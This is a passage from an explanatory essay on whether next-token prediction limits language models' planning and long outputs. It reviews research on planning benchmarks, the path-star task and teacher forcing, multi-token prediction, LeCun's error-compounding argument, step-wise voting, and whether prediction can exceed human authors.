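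Models have also improved more slowly on tasks they must do without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the time horizon of models answering without it. This horizon takes about twice as long to double as the one for software tasks on which models may reason in writing. The two sets of tasks differ, but Redwood Research thinks the gap exists because most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

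### Formal planning problems

A formal planning problem lists some objects, a starting situation, the allowed actions and a goal. For example, a truck and a package are in Paris and the package has to get to London. A valid plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. A program can verify that a plan works by checking every step. For years, researchers used such problems to argue that language models can't plan.

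*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with classical planners, which are programs written specifically for planning problems. The comparison used 360 new problems of eight kinds, some of which need plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models could reason in writing but could not use tools. A second version of the problems replaced every name with a random string, so that a word like "unstack" no longer gave a clue to what an action does.

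| | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognised a familiar type of problem behind the random names, but only for four of the eight types. On the other four, it solved just seven fewer problems in total with random names. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps, whereas GPT-5.4, a later model in the same series, reached a depth of seven when it couldn't write its reasoning down. The two tasks are different, but the contrast shows that a model may need little foresight beyond what it writes down to produce a very long plan. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to specific training for reasoning, so next-token prediction alone doesn't explain it.

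The models were much less efficient than the classical planners, which often need only seconds on a single processor core. Their performance also varied by type of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems of one kind, compared with 23 for the best classical planner overall. It solved only 16 of 45 problems about coordinating rovers, while that planner solved 31.

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any plan that worked. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested how often Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest one. The model had to dig certain blocks out of many towers and stack them in a given order. It found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 such blocks, while a common classical planner failed or produced unnecessarily long plans at around 25. Across all difficulty levels, about 58% of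 the model's plans were valid and 21% were the shortest possible. When each tower contained two of the blocks, so the model had to account for how they got in each other's way, about as many of its plans were valid, but only 10% were the shortest possible. Bohnet and colleagues suspect that the model had learned an efficient routine that worked only for the simpler case and used a wasteful one for the harder case.

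Less familiar problems are harder even for newer models. *MindTopo* (2026) tests planning with puzzles about spatial relations such as enclosure. GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, solved 82% of the easy planning puzzles, while people solved almost 100%. It averaged 50% over all the planning puzzles.

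## Can training on next tokens fail to teach planning, and do larger targets help?

The chain rule guarantees that a perfect next-token predictor exists for any text, and Cao and Vempala's theorem assumes that training finds the best network of a given size. Training falls far short of this on some very simple planning puzzles. A transformer could in principle solve them, but after hundreds of thousands of examples it still guesses at the only step that requires planning. Researchers disagree about the cause, and several have tried to fix the problem by training models to predict more than the next token.

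### Teacher forcing

When a model generates text, it continues from the tokens it has already written. During pretraining, it instead predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. If the training text is "The capital of Germany is lovely in spring" and the model predicts "Berlin" after "is", it still gets "lovely" as the input for its next prediction. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe two practical advantages of this method in *Looking beyond the next token*. The computer can process every position in a text at once, and the model's mistakes don't accumulate during training.

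Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that teacher forcing can make a problem so easy during training that the model never learns to solve it. The better-known complaint, that small errors compound when a model generates a long text, assumes that the model has learned to predict each token accurately. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on some tasks it never does, because an early token depends on a later one and the model would have to work out the ending first.

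### The path-star task

Their example is the path-star task, a close relative of the puzzle that Xu, Jettkant and Ruis used. Suppose again that three paths lead away from a point A, namely B–C–D, E–F–G and H–I–J, and that the goal is G. Given the same kind of shuffled list of connections, the model now has to write the whole path, A–E–F–G, instead of just naming the first point after A. This is what it has to do at each token:

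| Path supplied so far | Next token | What it takes to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| A | E | tracing the path back from G to F to E |
| A, E | F | finding the connection that starts at E |
| A, E, F | G | finding the connection that starts at F |

With teacher forcing, the path supplied so far is always correct, so the model can predict F and G with a single lookup each, without using the goal. Once it has learned to do this, its loss on those tokens is close to zero, and nearly all the remaining training signal comes from E. A model that guesses between B, E and H has a loss of about 1.6 bits there, and it can do better only by learning the whole method of tracing the path back from the goal.

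As in Xu, Jettkant and Ruis's puzzles, a partly correct method doesn't help. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe finding the correct one as a search through combinations of simple operations. With 10 possible operations at each of four steps, there would be 10,000 combinations, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the path. This puzzle requires repeating the same operation, and they acknowledge that the search is much shorter if the model happens to favour doing that.

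If the model had to predict F without seeing E, it would have to take the first step of the full solution, which is to find the point before G. Revealing E removes the need to learn that step. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

They trained a small transformer and a Mamba network, which has a different architecture, from scratch. They also trained GPT-2 Large, an older pretrained language model with about 770 million parameters. Each model was trained on 200,000 puzzles and tested on new puzzles of the same shape. The table shows the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large got right. Path lengths include the starting point.

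| Puzzle | Guessing | Ordinary training | Training without revealing the answer | Writing the path backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 points | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 20 points | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of 5 points | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 paths of 5 points | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 paths of 5 points | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, the models did no better than guessing. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, even when it led to the wrong place. The exception was the puzzles with 20 paths.

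To stop the copying, the researchers replaced the revealed part of the answer with meaningless placeholder tokens. GPT-2 Large then solved most of the puzzles, and it learned the points near the goal first, as expected if it was working backwards. This training is difficult, however, and the two networks trained from scratch almost completely failed. Writing the path backwards was much easier for all three models, because each point then follows from the one before it by a simple lookup. The models could therefore handle the connections, and their difficulty came only from the order in which they had to write the path.

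Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. In their example, Alex and Bob set out to defeat an evil king, but Bob turns on Alex and loses the fight. Bob then reveals that he was a double agent and lost on purpose. The author must have planned this explanation before writing the betrayal. But during training, the model has already seen the betrayal when it predicts the explanation, so it can fit the explanation to the earlier events without learning that the author planned it first. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that such a model would invent arbitrary twists and then improvise reasons for them. They did not test this or try very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

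### Is teacher forcing to blame?

Later papers, including *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), have reproduced the failure, but researchers disagree about its cause. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) trained small transformers to predict only the first step, so there was no later step to copy. They still failed. Bachmann and Nagarajan got the same result and see it as support for their explanation, because they argue that copying is harmful precisely because it leaves the model only the first step to learn from. Frydenlund instead asks why the first step is so hard to learn when the model has been told the goal.

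Part of the answer seems to be how the puzzle is presented. A language model reads in order, so it can't use later connections in the list when it processes an earlier one. Frydenlund put the question before the list and kept each path's connections together and in order. Small transformers trained with teacher forcing then learned the task in all 11 training runs, for every number of paths from two to five. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because this layout always puts the first step the same distance from the goal in the list, so a model can jump straight to it without tracing the path.

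Overfitting also contributes to the failure. There are so many possible puzzles that a model almost never sees the same map with two different goals, so it can fit its training data with accidental patterns. Frydenlund found that adding copies of each map with other goals helped some encoder-decoder models, which read the whole puzzle in both directions before they write. On puzzles with three paths and shuffled connections, 5 of 11 runs succeeded, even with teacher forcing. Decoder-only models, the type behind today's language models, never succeeded on the shuffled puzzles, although Frydenlund proved that one could represent a solution.

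A year later, decoder-only models did learn the shuffled task. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) randomly hid or replaced some of the revealed path during training. When E is hidden, the model has to find F by working back from G, which is a shorter version of finding E. Frydenlund concludes that the model can keep its shortcut as long as it also trains on easier versions of the real problem. This fits the finding that small transformers can learn to search much further ahead when trained on a mix of shallow and deep puzzles.

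Frydenlund calls the broader case against next-token training "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". But all the remedies Frydenlund tried, including hiding tokens, worked less well as the paths became longer or more numerous.

Thankaraj and colleagues changed only the training text and kept ordinary next-token training. In some of the examples, they inserted a copy of a later part of the path before the first step, between two special markers. With paths of five points, accuracy rose to 100% for puzzles with 2, 5 and 20 paths, even when the model wrote the path directly. With two paths of ten points, the model still scored 50% when it wrote the path directly, but one version of the method reached 91% when the model first wrote an intermediate goal of its own.

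These results rule out the strongest form of Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim, since models can learn the task with teacher forcing and next-token prediction. But ordinary training can still fail to teach a decision that everything else depends on, and the failure barely raises the average loss. On a puzzle with two paths of five points, guessing the first step adds one bit of loss, which is only 0.25 bits per token over the four points the model has to predict.

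### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens from the same preceding text. In a common version, one shared network has several output layers, called heads, each of which predicts the token at a different position. In the example above, when the path so far is A, three heads must predict E, F and G. The second head can't use E to find F, because E isn't in its input. Training minimises the average loss of the heads. Afterwards, developers can drop the extra heads and generate text one token at a time.

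Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on puzzles with two paths of five points. A transformer with 16 million parameters stayed at 50% accuracy with ordinary next-token training, however much data it had. When it was trained to predict one extra token as well, it reached 100% after 500,000 puzzles.

To see whether the method helps only because it prevents copying, they tried a binary tree, in which the path forks at every point before the last, so knowing the previous point no longer settles the next one. Without that shortcut, ordinary training did begin to teach the task, and accuracy rose with more data and larger models. Multi-token prediction still did better in most cases, especially when the data or the model was small. So copying explains much of the failure on the star-shaped puzzles, but predicting further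 ahead has a benefit beyond preventing copying.

Huang and colleagues traced this benefit to the order in which a network learns. They analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on puzzles with two three-point paths, such as A–B–C and A–D–E. If the goal is E, the input ends with "E A" and the model has to continue with D and then E.

1. The extra head has to predict the second of these tokens, E, which is always one place before the end of the input. The first layer therefore learns to look one place back.
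2. The list of connections contains the pair "D E". Looking one place back from E in that pair leads to D.
3. The second layer learns to find the goal E in the list and retrieve the D that the first layer has linked to it.

The network therefore starts from the goal and works backwards. The extra head makes this possible by training the first layer directly. In ordinary training, the first layer can learn only through the second, which at the start averages over the whole input. The correct next token, D, is never one place before the end of the input, so training reduces the first layer's attention to that position. Huang and colleagues prove this for their simplified network.

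They found similar behaviour in a standard 25-million-parameter transformer on puzzles with five paths of five points each. After ordinary training, the model solved 97% of its training puzzles but only 20% of new ones, and it attended mainly to the starting point. A model trained to predict three tokens at a time solved every puzzle and attended mainly to the goal.

Huang and colleagues also tried two less artificial tasks. In 3-SAT, the model has to set seven variables to true or false so that 45 conditions hold. In Countdown, it has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 by computing (97 − 40)/(14 − 11). The 3-SAT model had 5.3 million parameters and the Countdown model had 85 million. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

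| Tokens predicted at a time | 3-SAT | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 10.4 | 60.3 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 60.4 |
| 3 | 69.5 | 63.2 |
| 5 | 82.8 | 62.8 |
| 7 | 87.5 | 64.9 |

The difference between the two tasks is surprising, since both require the model to work out a solution before it writes the first token. This may be because a 3-SAT answer has only seven values. If each value is one token, a model that predicts seven tokens at once has to produce the whole answer in one step.

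The results also depend on details of the set-up. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) tested small transformers on puzzles with five paths of five points, the same shape that Huang and colleagues' larger network solved. Models with two or four heads failed. The paper's method, which trains a model to predict the order of upcoming tokens, reached 100%.

Developers already use multi-token prediction in large models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Next, Nemotron 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash, according to Huang and colleagues. The extra predictions make generation faster, because a model can use them to draft several tokens and then check the whole draft in one pass, which takes less time than producing each token separately. Developers may have adopted the method for this speed, so its use in these models isn't evidence that it improves their planning.

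### Predicting internal states

A model with three heads never has to predict more than three tokens ahead. Teoh and colleagues avoid this fixed limit by also training the model to predict its own next internal state. During training, a small extra network predicts that state from the current state and the true next token. Each state must help predict both the next token and the next state, so information about distant tokens can reach earlier states. Developers can discard the extra network after training.

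The method solved close to 100% of path-star puzzles in all three shapes that Teoh and colleagues tried, the largest of which had seven paths of seven points. None of the other methods they tested, including multi-token prediction, did so in all three. On Countdown, ordinary training reached 33.1% accuracy. Predicting one extra token raised this to 39.2%, and predicting one internal state ahead raised it to 54.8%. With eight steps instead of one, the two methods were almost equal, with token prediction at 57.3% and state prediction at 58.7%.

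Multi-token prediction therefore helped far more on Countdown in Teoh and colleagues' experiment than in Huang and colleagues', but the set-ups differed. Teoh and colleagues used half as many training problems, held back some target numbers for testing, and gave the model eight filler tokens to compute with before it answered. Most false equations came at the end of a solution, when the model had used up its options and wrote something like "7 × 3 = 24" to reach the target.

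The gains were much smaller on ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and tested them on eight general benchmarks.

| Training target | Perplexity | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 10.52 | 58.8% |
| Next token and two more | 11.00 | 58.7% |
| Next token and two internal states | 10.88 | 59.2% |

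Both additions made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token. Predicting internal states raised the average accuracy by 0.4 points, but not consistently across benchmarks, and multi-token prediction brought no gain. These benchmarks consist mostly of short multiple-choice questions, so planning may not help much on them. The clearest practical benefit was that drafting tokens from predicted states made generation up to 3.3 times as fast.

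When a model predicts many states one after another, each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds a longer-range prediction, in which the model summarises a window of recent states and predicts the next window's summary in a single step. The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

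| Training method | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 8.8% |
| Multi-token prediction | 9.2% |
| Prediction of the next internal state | 10.6% |
| Prediction of internal states on two time scales | 11.3% |

Programming may benefit more than multiple-choice questions because early lines of a program have to fit later ones. But the second time scale adds less than a percentage point, and all four models fail on almost nine problems in ten. The experiment can't show whether the advantage would hold in a model hundreds of times larger. Teoh and colleagues expect larger models to need a more powerful extra network and don't yet know which parts of their method matter at that scale.

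### Predicting whole sentences

All of these methods keep the token as the unit of generation. In 2024, researchers at Meta tried a larger unit with their Large Concept Models, the biggest of which had 7 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues describe these models as treating each sentence as a single "concept", represented by a list of numbers called an embedding. The models predict the embedding of the next sentence from those before it, and a decoder turns the prediction back into words. A text of 1,000 sentences becomes a sequence of 1,000 items instead of perhaps 20,000 tokens, so distant parts of the text are much closer together in the sequence.

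The extension argument could support using larger units like these, since a model of books or projects might work with scenes or decisions instead of words. But larger units make uncertainty harder to express. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but there are too many possible sentences to list and do the same. Suppose the heroine of a story is equally likely to leave or to stay. A model that predicts the single embedding with the smallest average error will choose a point halfway between the embeddings for the two outcomes, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

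A later system, CALM (2025), works with smaller units. It compresses a fixed number of tokens into one list of numbers and predicts the next list. Like the Large Concept Models, it needs its own way of turning predictions into text. Researchers have also kept token-by-token generation but trained models to predict a summary of the text to come. This is closer to the approach of Shi and colleagues, which uses larger units only during training and leaves generation unchanged.

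### From puzzles to ordinary text

The path-star task leaves out most of what could help a model learn to plan. The points have random labels, so the label E gives no hint that it leads to G. In the original version, all the puzzles are the same length. The answer contains only one real decision, and the reasoning behind it never appears in the text.

People often write their reasoning before their conclusion. A proof may announce its strategy, and a textbook's worked solution shows the steps before the result. Teacher forcing helps with such texts because the model learns to predict each step from the correct earlier steps. This may help explain why Xu, Jettkant and Ruis's models learned to solve deep puzzles so quickly once they trained on written searches.

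*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find the shortest route through a network, with the working written out before the answer. The working can record the shortest distance to each point reached so far, so the model doesn't have to compare exponentially many routes. However, the transformers learned more easily from inefficient working, which included backtracking, than from efficient working. Written working can therefore make a problem learnable without teaching the most efficient way to solve it.

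Models can also learn some planning when the text doesn't spell it out. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B sometimes choose the rhyme at the end of a couplet in advance. Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument implies that training should do little to teach this, because the rhyme is usually easy to predict once the rest of the line is known, just as F is easy to predict once the path has reached E. Unlike the puzzles, though, poems offer partial clues, such as the subject of the verse, and some rhymes take much less preparation than others. These models are also far larger than the ones in most path-star experiments.

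Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture is most plausible for texts whose writers plan the ending first and then leave the plan out, such as detective novels. One remedy is to put the plan back into the training text. Thankaraj and colleagues' method can insert a note in a story to say what a later sentence will be, so that the model learns to write towards that sentence. A model can also write its own outline first, as GPT-5.6 Luna did for its novels, so that much of the planning becomes text it can refer to. The model still has to come up with a good ending for the outline, and experiments with star-shaped puzzles can't show how well next-token training teaches it to do so.

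## Do small errors add up until long outputs fail?

Even with a good plan, a model has to carry it out token by token, and it can go wrong at any of them. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, argued that this dooms autoregressive language models. If e is the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, an answer of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, has a 13% chance of being correct. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The result depends heavily on e:

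| Error rate per token | 200 tokens correct | 2,000 tokens correct | Length with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | almost 0% | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 82% | 14% | 693 tokens |
| 0.01% | 98% | 82% | 6,931 tokens |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 98% | 69,314 tokens |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors can write about ten times as much with the same chance of failure. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* compares this to chip manufacturing. If a chip takes 1,000 production steps and each is 99.9% reliable, only 37% of the chips work. If each step is 99.99% reliable, about 90% do. So the formula rules out only outputs of unlimited length, and only if the error rate e stays the same as the text gets longer.

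### What the formula assumes

The chain rule gives a version of the formula that is always true:

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

Here eₜ is the chance that token t takes the text outside the set of correct answers, given that the text was still inside it before that token. LeCun's formula follows if eₜ is the same for every token. The formula also assumes that the model never repairs an error. His slides from September 2025 add the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

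LeCun's definition allows any number of correct answers. "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "Germany's capital is Berlin" are both correct, so choosing between them is not an error. e will usually be lower for writing a letter, where many words would do, than for working out a sum, where only one digit is right.

If errors are not independent, the average error rate can be misleading. Suppose one output in ten goes wrong at the start and has errors in a tenth of its tokens, while the other nine have none. The average error rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 13% of 200-token outputs are flawless, but 90% are.

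Errors are also more likely at some tokens than at others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that most tokens follow easily from the text around them, and that a small share, about 9% by one measurement, carries most of the risk. Uneven risk helps long texts if the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text, but not by itself. If 20 of 200 tokens have an error rate of 10% and the rest have none, the chance of a flawless text is 12%, slightly worse than with 1% everywhere. If a text four times as long had only twice as many risky tokens, its chance would be 1.5%, compared with 0.03% under LeCun's formula. Arbuzov and colleagues expect this slower growth because even a book-length argument needs only a limited number of critical decisions, but they have not tested it on a benchmark.

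### How accuracy falls with length

LeCun's formula describes some older models well. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without special training for reasoning on tasks of 5 to 50 steps. On two of the three tasks, the formula explained more than 90% of the variation in accuracy. When tracking seven variables, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got an estimated 98.7% of steps right. At that rate, the formula predicts 52% accuracy at 50 steps, and the model reached 55%. The third task involved alliances and rivalries, where one wrong relationship makes many others wrong, and even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% after about five steps.

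The formula fits poorly for models that reason in writing. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and adding long numbers, with 200,000 prompts in total. Accuracy stayed close to 100% for short tasks and then dropped. In a simple case of their own formula, the accuracy for a task of length c is

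1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise in the model's calculations. The table compares the two formulas, with r and e chosen so that both give 50% at 100 steps.

| Steps | LeCun's formula | Raju and Netrapalli's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Raju and Netrapalli think that models pay slight attention to irrelevant tokens, which pushes their internal results a little off. A small deviation does no harm, because the model still picks the right token and the next step starts from that exact token. Over a long context, the deviations add up until the model picks a wrong one. Their formula failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition but worked once the prompt prescribed a method. The prompt can also change the error rate. On multiplication, Flash did better than Pro when its prompt had it label each digit with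 its place in the number.

*Limited Reasoning Space* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) defends a more pessimistic version of LeCun's argument. In its model of reasoning, each step adds a little noise and magnifies the noise from earlier steps. Cutting the noise to a tenth therefore adds only a fixed number of steps before the reasoning fails, whereas cutting the error rate to a tenth in LeCun's formula allows outputs ten times as long. However, the paper's equations leave out the noise correction that comes from picking an exact token at each step. The paper proposes that a model should compress its reasoning into a short summary when uncertainty builds up, and continue from there.

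### Carrying out a plan that is already given

When a model fails at a long task, it may have had a bad plan, lacked some knowledge, or made a mistake in carrying out the plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated mistakes in carrying out the plan. Models were given a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. For example, if "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The list of words is the plan, and the dictionary contains all the necessary knowledge.

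They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, at first without written reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family almost always got the first total right. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, which did best, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted considerably longer, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish. This is surprising because the task requires no knowledge that a larger model could have stored. The models could look up a number or add two numbers almost perfectly when given either task alone, but they had trouble doing both while keeping track of the total.

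Sinha and colleagues also turned LeCun's formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs an error, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

Raising a model's per-step accuracy, p, from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on single steps, but it increases the length of the tasks the model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. A model's loss can therefore improve more and more slowly while the length of the tasks it can do grows quickly.

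### Learning from one's own mistakes, in the wrong way

The formula for H assumes that the hundredth step is no harder than the first, but in the experiment, accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. The largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, remained almost perfect. But all of these models did worse when more of the earlier answers were wrong, and being larger did not help.

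Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suspect it comes from next-token prediction. A transcript full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total, so a model that predicts the likely continuation will make more mistakes. A model also gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because teacher forcing makes it continue from the true text throughout pretraining. Self-conditioning makes recovery harder, but it doesn't change the chance of a flawless output, which the first error has already ruled out.

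Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right answer rather than write the most likely continuation. Another is that they could not see their earlier reasoning and did not refer back to their earlier answers. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not solve the problem, but showing models only the most recent turns helped.

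Written reasoning also lets a model do far more in a single turn. When models received many words at once and had to give the total immediately, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. The table shows how many words models with written reasoning could handle with at least 80% accuracy. The last column gives the error rate this would imply under LeCun's formula.

| Model | Steps | Implied error rate |
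|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These models are all from 2025, so the figures don't show what current models can do.

Later work has looked more closely at what in the context lowers accuracy. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on keeping a counter that they had to write down and read back at every step. Extra blocks of text in the context made the models much worse at keeping the counter but affected their handling of individual items far less. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) suggests that a model's earlier output can lower its accuracy even when that output is unrelated to the current problem, and recommends keeping the context short.

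### What repairing errors changes

Suppose a model gets 1% of tokens wrong but consistently corrects 90% of these errors before they do lasting harm. Its rate of lasting errors is then 0.1% per token.

| Share of errors repaired | 200 tokens without a lasting error | Length with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 69 tokens |
| 50% | 37% | 138 tokens |
| 90% | 82% | 693 tokens |
| 99% | 98% | 6,931 tokens |

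The chance that a text ends on track falls towards zero as it gets longer if some errors are permanent, but not if the model can eventually repair every error. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) describes a process that switches between on track and off track. If the chance of going off track is 1% at each token and the chance of getting back is 10%, the text is on track 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, of the time in the long run. A text of 200,000 tokens is then as likely to end on track as one of 200.

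A model has to detect an error before it can repair it. When Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total at every turn, Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context. Qwen3 models with written reasoning hardly improved, and sometimes made new mistakes while checking. A correct final answer doesn't prove that a model repaired an error. In Chapra and colleagues' tests, 14.5% of correct answers followed faulty reasoning, apparently through luck. Checking is more reliable when a program can do it, for instance by verifying each step of a formal proof.

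### A million steps without an error

Another way to deal with errors is to vote at every step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), a system based on the small model GPT-4.1 mini solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. For each move, the system prompted the model afresh with only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and collected more until one was three votes ahead of any other.

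If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one gets k votes ahead first with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99%, requiring a lead of three votes results in about one error per 970,000 moves and a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so voting can make very long tasks feasible with a moderate number of votes per move.

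However, voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on a puzzle in which two groups of pieces have to swap places along a row. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the version with 16 pieces per side, which takes 288 moves, 96% of the time. It never solved the version with 15, which takes 255. On a few moves in the shorter puzzle, the model was wrong more than half the time, so adding votes made the wrong move more likely to win. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model work out eight moves at a time whenever its votes disagreed, so that it could detect moves that led to a contradiction. With this change, it solved both versions every time.

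Errors also clustered in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026), which tested whether the open model gpt-oss-120b could compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint of a text. This took 196 calls to simple tools, and the model had to carry four numbers correctly from one call to the next. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a result were correct, or 62%, compared with the 14% that LeCun's formula gives for an error rate of 1%. But another 71 runs never produced a result, partly because the model got stuck or stopped early. Seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation. Without its earlier reasoning in the context, the model's success rate collapsed. Deleting a model's history therefore isn't a general cure for self-conditioning, because the model may still need information in it.

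LeCun's argument doesn't prove that long outputs must fail, but he is right that errors limit their length. The usable length depends on how often a model makes an error that nothing later repairs, and a low average error rate is not enough if the model always fails at the same step. Repairs can also come from outside the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents, finds that their reliability increasingly depends on the software around the model, which organises the work and helps with recovery from failures. The survey also finds that no theory can yet predict how an agent's performance declines as tasks get longer.

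## Does the reasoning come from predicting human text or from reinforcement learning?

According to the extension argument, a model's ability to reason comes mostly from prediction. A common objection is that a model trained to predict human writing can't reason better than the people who wrote it, and that surpassing them takes another kind of training. The models that did best at formal planning and long calculations were trained with reinforcement learning as well as prediction, so their success doesn't show how well a model trained only on prediction can reason.

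### Is a predictor limited to the level of its authors?

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that there is no such limit, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. His extreme example is predicting prime factors, but ordinary writing has milder versions of the problem. The results section of a scientific paper describes how an experiment turned out, and a news story may describe events that nobody foresaw. The writers only had to record what happened, but a model has to predict it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which doctors write case histories of a new disease they don't understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. A weak model guesses "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To keep improving, a model eventually needs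 a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors has.

People make mistakes without knowing it, but a predictor has to work out which mistake a particular person will make. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can reproduce someone's errors without being as prone to them herself. Authors also have more time than the model, which has to predict each word of a carefully revised text in a single pass through its layers. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human".

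Some readers objected to this comparison because a task's difficulty depends on how well it has to be done. Nobody can perfectly predict the signals from their own eyes, but people predict them well enough to get around. Other readers defended the weaker claim that training keeps rewarding better prediction even after a model reaches human level. The objection doesn't apply to this claim, but the claim doesn't guarantee that a model will surpass human level. Training also rewards a model for factoring enormous numbers, which no model learns to do.

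A bolder version of the argument considers the whole collection of texts at once. One author might describe a drug's side effects and another the chemistry of a related compound, and the two texts together might imply something that neither author knew. The limit would then be whatever follows from all the texts combined, which could be far more than the best author knows.

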